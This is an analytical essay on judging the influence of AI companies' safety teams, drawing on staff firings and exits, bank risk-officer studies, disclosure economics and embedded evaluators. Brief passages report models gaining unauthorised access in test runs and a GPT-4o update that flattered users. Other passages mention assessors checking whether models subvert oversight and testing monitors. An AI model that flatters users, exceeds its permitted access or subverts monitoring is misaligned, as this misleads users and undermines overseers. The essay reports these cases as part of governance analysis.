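OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, whom CNN (2026) calls one of its top safety executives, after she was accused of discrimination. She had opposed the planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She told the Wall Street Journal that the accusation was "absolutely false", while OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. OpenAI later shelved adult mode. Her objection may therefore have been sound, or even have had some effect, but the decision to shelve adult mode doesn't settle whether the discrimination complaint was genuine.

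### The October dismissals and the role of METR

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed around October 1, 2026, had worked on some of its most sensitive safety problems. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack and had studied how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning. Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the hack independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published its report in late August. Korbak said that about a month later, the head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him orally, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*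 (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job."

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations of its rules on information. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. On October 9, the company announced that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it said. It also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. It did not say what information they had mishandled, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

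In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues answer some of the allegations. They write that Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting and asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. They also write that Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models monitorable, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

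They also deny leaking information to the press about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and say the article based on that leak damaged their work. They had heard a rumour that somebody had shared a memo intended for the board, but OpenAI never raised it with them.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could still have told it something confidential. The letter concedes that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the investigation. When rules are that unsettled, an honest employee can easily break one, and a manager who wants to get rid of someone has little trouble finding a violation. The three told NPR that OpenAI had used pretexts (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), but this would be hard for them to prove without the company's records.

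Outsiders could judge the case better if they knew how OpenAI treats similar breaches elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if it had also dismissed a product engineer who gave a supplier too much information, and the researchers' explanation would be more convincing if it had only warned that engineer. OpenAI has published no such comparison, and confidentiality makes one unlikely.

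The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access inside the company, including METR. However, evaluators also need employees who will explain what is missing from the documents. A new contact who has seen Korbak lose his job may check every message with a lawyer first. California's whistleblower protection would not help much, because it does not cover informal disclosures to outside evaluators.

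Even on the researchers' account, the dismissals are better evidence that safety staff at OpenAI lack job security than that they had no influence. Management has little reason to fire people it can ignore. Balesni was dealing with directors and top executives, which suggests that he had some influence, though it did not protect him.

### Exits at other companies

Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page public letter. In it he warned that "the world is in peril" and described how difficult it was to make sure that an organisation's principles really guided what it did, according to 10News. He did not mention a particular launch or an overruled objection. He planned to write and study poetry, so he did not leave for a better offer from a competitor. The letter suggests he was uneasy about Anthropic's choices, but it gives little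 evidence of who makes them.

He resigned in the same week as several others. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) acknowledges that the people who left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had different reasons, but its description of them as people in charge of safety who left over ethical concerns is too broad. One OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's plans for advertising, and the best-known people to leave xAI that week were cofounders who did not run its safety work.

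xAI had lost three people with safety roles around the turn of the year: Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen. They announced their departures without giving reasons. Three exits would be unremarkable at a large company, but xAI had reported only four safety employees in 2025. If all three were among those four, xAI lost most of its specialists just as its chatbot was producing sexualised images of real people.

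Google DeepMind has had fewer public disputes of this kind. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a team there on supervising advanced AI, left to become a research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute. A scientist might make that move out of frustration, or because a new government institute offers an unusual chance to influence policy. Google DeepMind's safety staff may be more content than those at other companies, or they may only complain less in public.

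### What gives an exit weight

A senior employee's departure is more informative than a junior one's, mostly because senior staff have seen more decisions. A head of safety systems knows whether management changed a launch after her team objected, while a researcher two years out of university may never have attended a meeting where launches were discussed. But senior staff also get the best outside offers, so they are more likely to leave even when they are satisfied.

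A departing employee's stated reason is more useful if it is specific enough to check. Leike's complaint about priorities, for example, could be compared with the computing power his team received, but "I wanted a new challenge" fits almost any departure. People can also leave because nobody could do their job well. Two people cited in Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* described the task of Andrea Vallone, who worked on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, as "impossible". This could mean that management gave her too little support, or that nobody knows how to protect millions of people who become attached to a chatbot.

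A researcher's stated reason for leaving a company is more credible if they lose money by leaving. Suppose two researchers each give up $2 million in shares when they leave, and both criticise their old employer. One joins a university, while the other receives $5 million from a competitor. The first researcher's criticism is more credible because the second gained $3 million by leaving.

A departing employee's destination can show whether they wanted to leave a company or the whole industry. Leike and Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and continued doing safety research, which suggests that they still thought it was worth doing at a frontier AI company. Korbak and Dylan Scandinaro, who briefly led OpenAI's Preparedness team, had both worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Counting only the people who leave OpenAI for Anthropic would make the difference between the two companies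 look larger than it is.

AI researchers of all kinds change jobs often. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that young companies like Thinking Machines may struggle to get enough chips and often have few products to sell. Researchers may therefore prefer a large company for practical reasons, whatever they think of its safety policy.

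Several exits close together may have one cause, even though they look worse than the same number spread over years. If a respected leader resigns and four colleagues follow him to his new company, an observer learns about the leader's judgement and his colleagues' loyalty to him. Five people leaving separately for different employers, and complaining about the same overruled decision, would be much stronger evidence that the safety team lacked authority.

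### Comparing a team's exit rate with the company's

Kokotajlo's estimate implies that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI, or 47 percent, left over about eight months in 2024. OpenAI does not seem to have published its overall turnover, so any comparison with the company as a whole has to assume a rate.

If 15 percent of OpenAI's employees left each year, an ordinary group of 30 would lose about 10 percent of its members, or 3 people, in eight months. If 30 percent left each year, the group would lose about 21 percent, or around 6 people. The safety group lost 14. Even at the higher rate, a group of this size would lose 14 or more only about once in 600 times if each person decided independently.

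The resignations of Sutskever and Leike probably influenced others, so the 14 did not all decide to leave independently. Aschenbrenner may also be among the 14, and his dismissal should not count as a decision to leave. Without him, the figure would be 13 out of 30, or 43 percent, which is still high.

The choice of comparison group matters more. The whole company includes office managers and salespeople, whom Anthropic was not trying to recruit in the same way. OpenAI was also growing quickly, which lowers its overall departure rate because new employees seldom leave in their first few months. A fairer comparison would use researchers of similar seniority who joined in the same years but worked on other subjects. If 25 percent of those researchers left over the same period, the expected number of departures from the safety group would be 7 or 8, and the excess would fall to about 6.

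Those six exits might reflect lost influence, or Anthropic's particular interest in safety researchers. Given the known complaints about computing power and priorities, lost influence was at least part of the explanation in 2024. The four exits of summer 2026 are much harder to interpret, because nobody has given even a rough size for the group they belonged to. Exit rates are hardly useful for small teams, because one person moving abroad with a spouse produces a rate of 14 percent in a team of seven.

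### What it means when people stay

A lack of departures does not by itself show that a safety team has influence, though some people do stay because they expect to win arguments. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which popularised Wang's term "pacing" for slowing AI development to let safety work keep up. OpenAI then used the word in the title of its post announcing the August training pause. The employees who signed evidently still hoped to change the company's course, but management's use of their term was a much smaller concession than adopting their policy would have been.

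Other staff stay without expecting much influence. A tester may think her reports help colleagues even if the chief executive never reads them, or she may fear that someone less careful would replace her. Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. They may have kept their research but lost their say over the company's direction, so a low exit rate afterwards would not show that safety staff had regained influence.

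Money can also keep people from resigning. While OpenAI was preparing to go public in 2026, employees who resigned could lose their unvested shares, so a discontented researcher might reasonably wait another year.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and also the most likely to complain if they stay. After they leave, the organisation may look calmer because nobody is left to object. A safety team could lose its six most stubborn members in one year and none in the next, yet have less influence in the second year.

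The threat of leaving can still give a team influence, as it may have when OpenAI slowed down in August. But the threat works only while management wants to keep the team's members, and the October dismissals showed that OpenAI was willing to lose three experienced researchers at once. If the remaining staff are now afraid to speak, as Korbak and colleagues believe, fewer public complaints in 2027 could mean either that OpenAI had addressed employees' concerns or that employees had stopped voicing them.

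## Bank risk officers as a test of such indicators

Nobody seems to have checked whether the signs people watch at AI companies, such as reporting lines and senior departures, are associated with fewer accidents. Researchers have done a similar check for banks. A large bank usually has a chief risk officer, whose staff measure how much the bank could lose and try to keep traders and lenders within limits. Like the head of a safety team, this officer sometimes has to object to things colleagues expect to make money. Listed American banks publish facts about the officer's position every year, so researchers could compare the facts published before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 with each bank's losses during it.

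### An index of the risk officer's standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which appeared in the Journal of Finance in 2013, studied 72 listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. These held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, Ellul and Yerramilli collected six facts about each company, mostly from its public filings:

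- whether it had an officer in charge of risk across the whole company
- whether this person was an executive officer
- whether this person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay, without shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board committee overseeing risk had at least one independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

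The researchers combined the six facts into an index with principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives the most weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together. They therefore did not have to decide whether pay matters more than meetings. But the weights do not depend on how well each measure predicts losses.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis. A company one standard deviation higher on the index, a fairly ordinary difference, had about 11 percent less tail risk. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5 and 13 percent, depending on the statistical model. That would lower average tail risk from 4.7 percent to between 4.1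 and 4.4 percent, a modest improvement.

Companies with a high index at first seemed to own fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionate holdings of the very largest banks.

In 1994, 40 percent of the companies had a risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. From then on, outsiders could not tell a careful bank from a careless one by checking whether it had a risk officer. They could still use the officer's rank and pay to help judge, because even in 2009 fewer than half of the companies had their risk officer among the five highest-paid executives.

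Most of the pay figures are estimates. Companies had to disclose pay only for their top five executives, and the risk officer was in that group in only about a fifth of cases. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a salary just below that of the fifth-best-paid executive. They also tested the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee without the rest of the index. When they followed changes within each bank over time, neither was significantly associated with tail risk, although the full index was.

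### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

The index does not include the officer's reporting line. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) covers 372 American banks, but only 85, mostly larger ones, provided enough detail for it to include reporting lines. It compares each bank's arrangements in 2006 with its share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

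Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Aebi and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict of interest, since a chief executive who wants growth may neglect a subordinate's warnings.

These are very large differences, but only seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive. In a group of six, a single bank that loses 90 percent instead of 30 percent lowers the average return by 10 percentage points. The pattern also appeared in the banks' return on equity and remained when Aebi and colleagues accounted for how each bank had fared in the 1998 crisis. But those checks used the same few banks, so they can't rule out that one or two unusual cases produced much of the result.

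High rank did not seem to help. Banks with a risk officer on the executive board did not have significantly better returns than other banks. All six officers who reported to the chief executive sat on their banks' executive boards.

Having a separate board risk committee did not guarantee better returns either. In one of the main models, having one was associated with returns about 31 points lower, while each meeting it held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On these estimates, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year for its bank to do better than one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times.

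### Why a new risk officer might mean more risk

A third group of researchers, however, found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer made more use of new and risky derivatives (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, *The Hazards of Expert Control*, 2017). Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults, and a bank can use them to insure itself or to gamble. The study covered the years 1995 to 2010 and, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), the 157 largest American banks.

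Pernell and colleagues propose two explanations, the first of which concerns risk officers' goals. Many banks appointed risk officers after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed in response to accounting scandals such as Enron. Experts responsible for compliance with a law often exaggerate the danger of breaking it, because this makes their own work more important. But risk officers had learned to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit in proportion to the risk taken, according to *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), UC Irvine's summary of a talk by Dobbin. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says they came to regard a wide margin for error as a waste of shareholders' money and used derivatives to raise risk to the limit of what was allowed.

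For example, a bank's rules might let it risk losing $100 million on a bad day, while its cautious traders stay at $60 million. A risk officer who trusts her calculations could use derivatives to raise the potential loss to $95 million without breaking any rule. If she has underestimated the risk by 10 percent, the bank is over its limit, whereas at $60 million the same mistake would have kept it within the limit. A safety team at an AI company could do something similar if management judged it by how many models it helped to launch.

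The second explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to take risks afterwards. Once a bank had appointed a risk officer, its other managers may have become less careful. Engineers might also become less careful if they expect a safety team to catch their mistakes.

A simpler possibility is that a bank hires a risk officer because it already plans to trade more derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses did have higher scores on their index.

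Ellul and Yerramilli's results are compatible with those of Pernell and colleagues, who studied whether a bank appointed a risk officer and how many derivatives it then used. Ellul and Yerramilli also measured the officer's standing and compared it with later losses. Both results could hold if banks with junior risk officers expanded their derivatives business while banks with powerful ones avoided the worst losses. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, heavier derivatives trading was not associated with noticeably higher tail risk.

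### Cautious banks and strong risk officers

The biggest difficulty in all this research is telling cause from effect. A strong risk officer may make a bank more cautious, but a bank that is already cautious may also choose a strong risk officer, and it would have avoided large losses anyway.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks matched their controls to the risks they took, those that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened their controls most afterwards. Instead, they scored lower on the index than other banks in the following years and did not improve any faster. This suggests that some banks persistently take large risks with weak controls, and that this tendency probably explains part of the connection between the index and losses.

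To separate the two effects, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the influence of its fixed traits. They also used an instrumental variable, which should affect losses only through its effect on the index. For each bank, this was the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. A bank may strengthen its controls because its peers do, but its peers' decisions in 1999 should not directly change its own losses in 2008. When they used only the part of the index that this variable predicted, a higher index still went with lower tail risk.

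The method fails if banks of similar size also changed their business in similar ways after 1998, which is possible because Congress lifted some restrictions on banking in 1999. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in a bank's appetite for risk cannot explain the whole connection. Aebi and colleagues used data from 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused the reporting lines they observed, but they acknowledge having no valid instrument to rule out hidden causes.

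The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later provided a better test by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make changes under the law with banks that already met its requirements, and banks just above the asset thresholds with banks just below them.

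The researchers found no effect on risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes the final version of their research, in which they ran the analysis in 120 ways. Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of them, significantly higher in 14 percent, and not significantly different in 83 percent. By the usual standard of significance, chance alone would produce a significant reduction in about 2.5 percent.

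The Dodd-Frank results do not show that a powerful risk officer is useless, since a bank can comply with the law by appointing a weak one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues see their findings as complementing those of Ellul and Yerramilli, and suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having the officer or the committee. The law changed many other things at the same time, which could have hidden a small effect.

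If cautious banks choose strong risk officers, the index can still help predict which banks will get into trouble, because a strong officer is a sign of a cautious bank. But it is much weaker evidence that the officer can stop a bad decision. Similarly, an AI company that gives its safety team a high position may be a careful company whose team has never had to prevail in a disagreement.

### Which measures exist at AI companies

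Outsiders could already collect some of these facts about AI companies.

| Measure used for banks | Nearest counterpart at AI companies | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|
| A risk officer exists | A named head of safety for the whole company | Known at OpenAI; unclear at xAI |
| The officer's rank | The safety head's place among the executives | Partly known, often from leaked memos |
| Pay compared with the chief executive's | The same ratio for the safety head | Apparently not published, except possibly in Anthropic's share-sale filings |
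| Reporting to the board | The safety head's right to go directly to directors | Not published at OpenAI |
| Expertise on the risk committee | Directors with experience in AI safety | Known for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| Frequency of committee meetings | Meetings of the same committee | Apparently not published |

An empty post is also fairly easy to notice. Banking Dive reported that Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, before the bank run that led to its collapse. This is only one bank, but it is reasonable to ask about a vacancy of several months in an AI company's top safety job.

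Pay may have become slightly easier to study. Anthropic filed a registration statement before it sold shares to the public in 2026, and such filings normally list the pay of a company's top executives. The filing helps only if Anthropic's most senior safety official is among them. Google DeepMind's safety leaders are unlikely to be among the five best-paid executives of its parent company, Alphabet. The ratio would also need a new definition, because AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, which Ellul and Yerramilli left out when they measured the risk officer's pay.

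Even with complete data, five companies are too few for this kind of research. Suppose somebody ranked them by the standing of their safety heads and later by the harm their models had caused. By chance alone, the two rankings would match exactly in 1 of 120 cases and differ only by one swap between neighbours in another 4, for a total of about 4 percent. Any worse match would fail the usual 5 percent significance test, so the indicator would have to be almost perfect to be confirmed.

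Researchers also have no good measure of harm from AI to compare the indicators with. A bank's share price changes every trading day and its bad loans appear in its accounts, so researchers can see differences between banks even in years without a disaster. Severe accidents with AI models are rare, and much of the damage could fall on people who own no shares in the company. Counting smaller incidents could even reverse the result. Anthropic reportedly found cases of unauthorised access by its models when it reviewed its test runs. A company that had not done such a review would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer.

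The bank holding companies in these studies also share a supervisor, the Federal Reserve, and file detailed financial reports with it on a standard form, so a bad loan means much the same at each of them. No regulator appears to require AI companies to describe their safety leaders' positions in a common format. Even for banks, researchers disagreed about who counted as a risk officer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues object that Ellul and Yerramilli included some chief credit and compliance officers, which is why every company in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer by 2008, two years before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. At AI companies, one safety head may run model tests and another may mainly supervise content moderators, so researchers would have to decide who counts as a safety head before comparing companies.

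## How selective disclosure changes what each signal shows

Unlike banks, AI companies still choose most of what they publish about the people who manage their risks. A company can mislead outsiders without lying by announcing the launches it delayed for safety but not the objections it overruled. This is selective disclosure, which means revealing some facts and withholding others because of the impression they give. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out the conditions under which it fails to mislead outsiders.

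### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) argue that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news when the seller can withhold facts but cannot lie about them.

Suppose five AI companies spend 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent of their compute on safety work. Outsiders know these five figures but not which company each belongs to. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume the average, 6 percent, for every company. The companies at 10 and 8 percent therefore gain by publishing. Outsiders then assume 4 percent for the other three, so the company at 6 percent publishes too. The last two average 3 percent, which gives the company at 4 percent a reason to publish, and outsiders can work out that the remaining company is at 2 percent.

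Anthropic published its safety share for one week of July 2026, and its rivals do not seem to have published their own in response. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offers an explanation for their silence: outsiders often can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose.

If there are five more companies with the same five shares, none of which has ever measured its share, and the measured companies at 4 and 2 percent stay silent, outsiders see seven silent companies that average about 5.1 percent. The company at 4 percent now looks better silent than it would if it published, so it stays silent. The company at 6 percent still publishes. The two measured companies with the lowest shares can stay silent indefinitely because outsiders can't tell them from the companies that never measured.

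Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows that a drawback to publishing, such as helping competitors, has a similar effect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. A company with a respectable safety share might therefore keep it secret.

Outsiders should be more suspicious of silence about some signals than about others. Every company knows whom its head of safety reports to, and rivals would gain little from learning it, so refusing to say looks slightly bad. Silence about launch disputes is less suspicious, because an on-time launch with no reported dispute is as consistent with a strong safety team as with a weak one.

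Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains that a signal persuades when it is harder for a weak sender to produce than for a strong one. In his example, employers cannot observe ability, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. A degree can then convince an employer that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, because less able people would not find it worth the effort.

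Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to any AI company. Appointing a head of safety costs $1 million whether or not anybody will listen to her, so companies with strong and weak safety teams both do it. Letting outside assessors read internal records might cost a company with a strong safety team $20 million in staff time and lost secrets. A company that often overrules its team would pay the same $20 million and also expect $60 million of damage from what the assessors publish. Only the first company would invite them, so outsiders could infer from the invitation that its safety team is strong.

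A weak company may also invite an assessor if it can strike out embarrassing findings. If this reduces the expected damage to $20 million, the invitation costs the company $40 million in total and earns it a reputation worth $50 million. Outsiders therefore need to know the terms of an assessor's access before they treat that access as a good sign.

### What an announced delay is worth

Disclosure habits also change how much an outsider can learn from a delay. Suppose safety review delays 10 of every 100 launches at a company with a strong safety team and 2 of every 100 at a company with a weak one. The first company announces half of its delays, perhaps because it considers them routine. The second announces both of its delays because it wants the good publicity.

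| Per 100 launches | Strong team | Weak team | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review delays the launch | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| The company announces a safety delay | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The company announces no safety delay | 95 | 98 | 0.97 |

If companies announced every delay, an observer who initially thought strong and weak teams equally likely would put the chance of a strong team at 83 percent after seeing a delay. With these announcement habits, an announced delay raises that estimate only to 71 percent. Silence after one launch lowers it only from 50 to about 49 percent.

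Each launch without an announced delay can add to the evidence against a strong team. After 20 such launches, the combined ratio is about 0.54 and the chance of a strong team falls to 35 percent. This assumes that the company decides separately at each launch whether to announce a delay. If it has a policy of never discussing delays, silence after the first launch adds no further evidence.

The result depends heavily on the real announcement rates, which nobody outside the companies knows. If the strong company announced only 2 of its 10 delays, the ratio would be 1 and an announcement would not help outsiders tell the two companies apart. The ratio would also be 1 if the weak company blamed safety for three delays caused by software faults, because outsiders would then hear of five safety delays from each company. OpenAI's announcements about its Astra models in 2026 can be doubted for this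 reason, since the company had other reasons to wait.

### What companies publish themselves

A company writes about its safety work for customers, recruits, investors and lawmakers, and usually wants to reassure them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) forbids materially false or misleading statements, in blog posts as well as official documents, about catastrophic risks from a company's models or how the company manages those risks. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and it does not require a company to mention that its safety staff disagreed.

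Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much a true statement can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

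Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, but readers could not tell how close the judgment was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If anyone at Anthropic argued that they had, the public version did not show it.

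A company's post is more credible when it includes something the company would rather not admit, such as OpenAI's account of testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. In their posts, companies almost never name the people who argued for or against a launch.

### What leakers and former employees reveal

Some people who leak or leave think the public is in danger, while others want to win an internal argument, have a grudge, or work for a competitor. Executives leak too, so an anonymous source who praises a safety decision may be the person who made it. Former staff risk lawsuits if they break their duty of confidentiality, and until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements meant that even general criticism could cost them money. An anonymous source risks much less by exaggerating, although a careful reporter will look for a second source.

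Leaks to journalists are biased towards conflict. An employee whose objection led to a quiet three-week delay has little reason to contact a journalist. Leakers also tend to know only one team's side of a dispute, and may never learn what others told management.

Fear can further distort what leaks show. If a company with a strong safety team overrules five of its objections, and employees who feel safe speaking reveal two of them, the company will look the same to outsiders as one with a weak team that overrules twenty, where frightened employees also reveal only two.

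### What the law makes companies disclose

Legally required documents should be least affected by selective disclosure, because the law determines what they must cover. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

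The public does not see the more revealing material, which goes to the state. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymised and so will not help anyone compare companies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains that incidents can come to light when employees escalate them, and that the company then analyses whether it has to report them to the authorities.

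SB 53 also requires an anonymous internal channel for safety staff to report catastrophic dangers. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Safety staff can therefore reach the board regardless of whom they report to, but outsiders cannot see how many use the channel or how the directors respond.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to addressing a safety team's authority. Its chapter on safety and security commits companies to define who is responsible for managing severe risks, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and compute. It also calls on companies to let employees challenge decisions about such risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The EU's AI Act, which backs the code, allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide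 turnover, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But companies give their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries at most, so regulators may soon know much more about safety teams than the public does.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that the EU code requires independent evaluators to test models and that SB 315 in Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law. Such an audit could confirm that a required recommendation existed before a launch, but not that anyone seriously considered it.

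Securities filings carry the most direct liability. For a registration statement like Anthropic's, the Securities Act of 1933 covers misleading omissions as well as false statements, and investors can sue the directors as well as the company. But the law protects investors, so a company has to include only what matters to them. It would probably not have to include a dispute that postponed a launch by two weeks. Lawyers also like broad warnings that remain true whatever happens, for example that safety measures may fail.

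Listed companies must promptly announce the departure of certain top executives, such as the finance chief. The rule covers a head of safety only if she is a director or one of the few executives whose pay the company must disclose. But annual reports must state the total number of employees, so Anthropic's should at least provide a reliable denominator for calculating the share of its staff who work on safety.

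### What outside assessors may see and publish

Embedded assessors could in principle find out what the other channels leave out. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting them attend meetings to see how the company decides on deployments and whether this differs from its written process. Assessors could also interview staff and compare the answers with internal records, including those of past deployment decisions, which would show directly whether management followed its advisers.

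Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six evaluators have company hardware and desks, and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). METR had accepted much weaker terms for an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked that review entirely or redacted any part of it, although it removed nothing.

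Anthropic did use its right to redact METR's next large report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions but explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

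A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though they have more reason to trust it than to trust Anthropic's alone.

METR's report was about how much AI accelerates research at Anthropic, not about its safety team. But the assessors had much of what they would need to investigate that team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on headcount and training compute, which METR reviewed over eleven weeks. With a different assignment and more detailed records, the same people might have checked what share of headcount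 and compute went to safety.

Altman promised similar access at OpenAI in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

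| Assessor | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk reports and AI's effect on the pace of research | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors is preliminarily agreed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using staff discussions |
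| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides each request for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. The committee could learn about problems that management would not have reported.

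OpenAI can also ask assessors to postpone publication. A short delay gives engineers time to fix a security flaw, but a long one could keep a criticism unpublished until after the launch it concerns. METR's acceleration report came out one week after its assessment at Anthropic ended, so the company's review cannot have delayed it for long.

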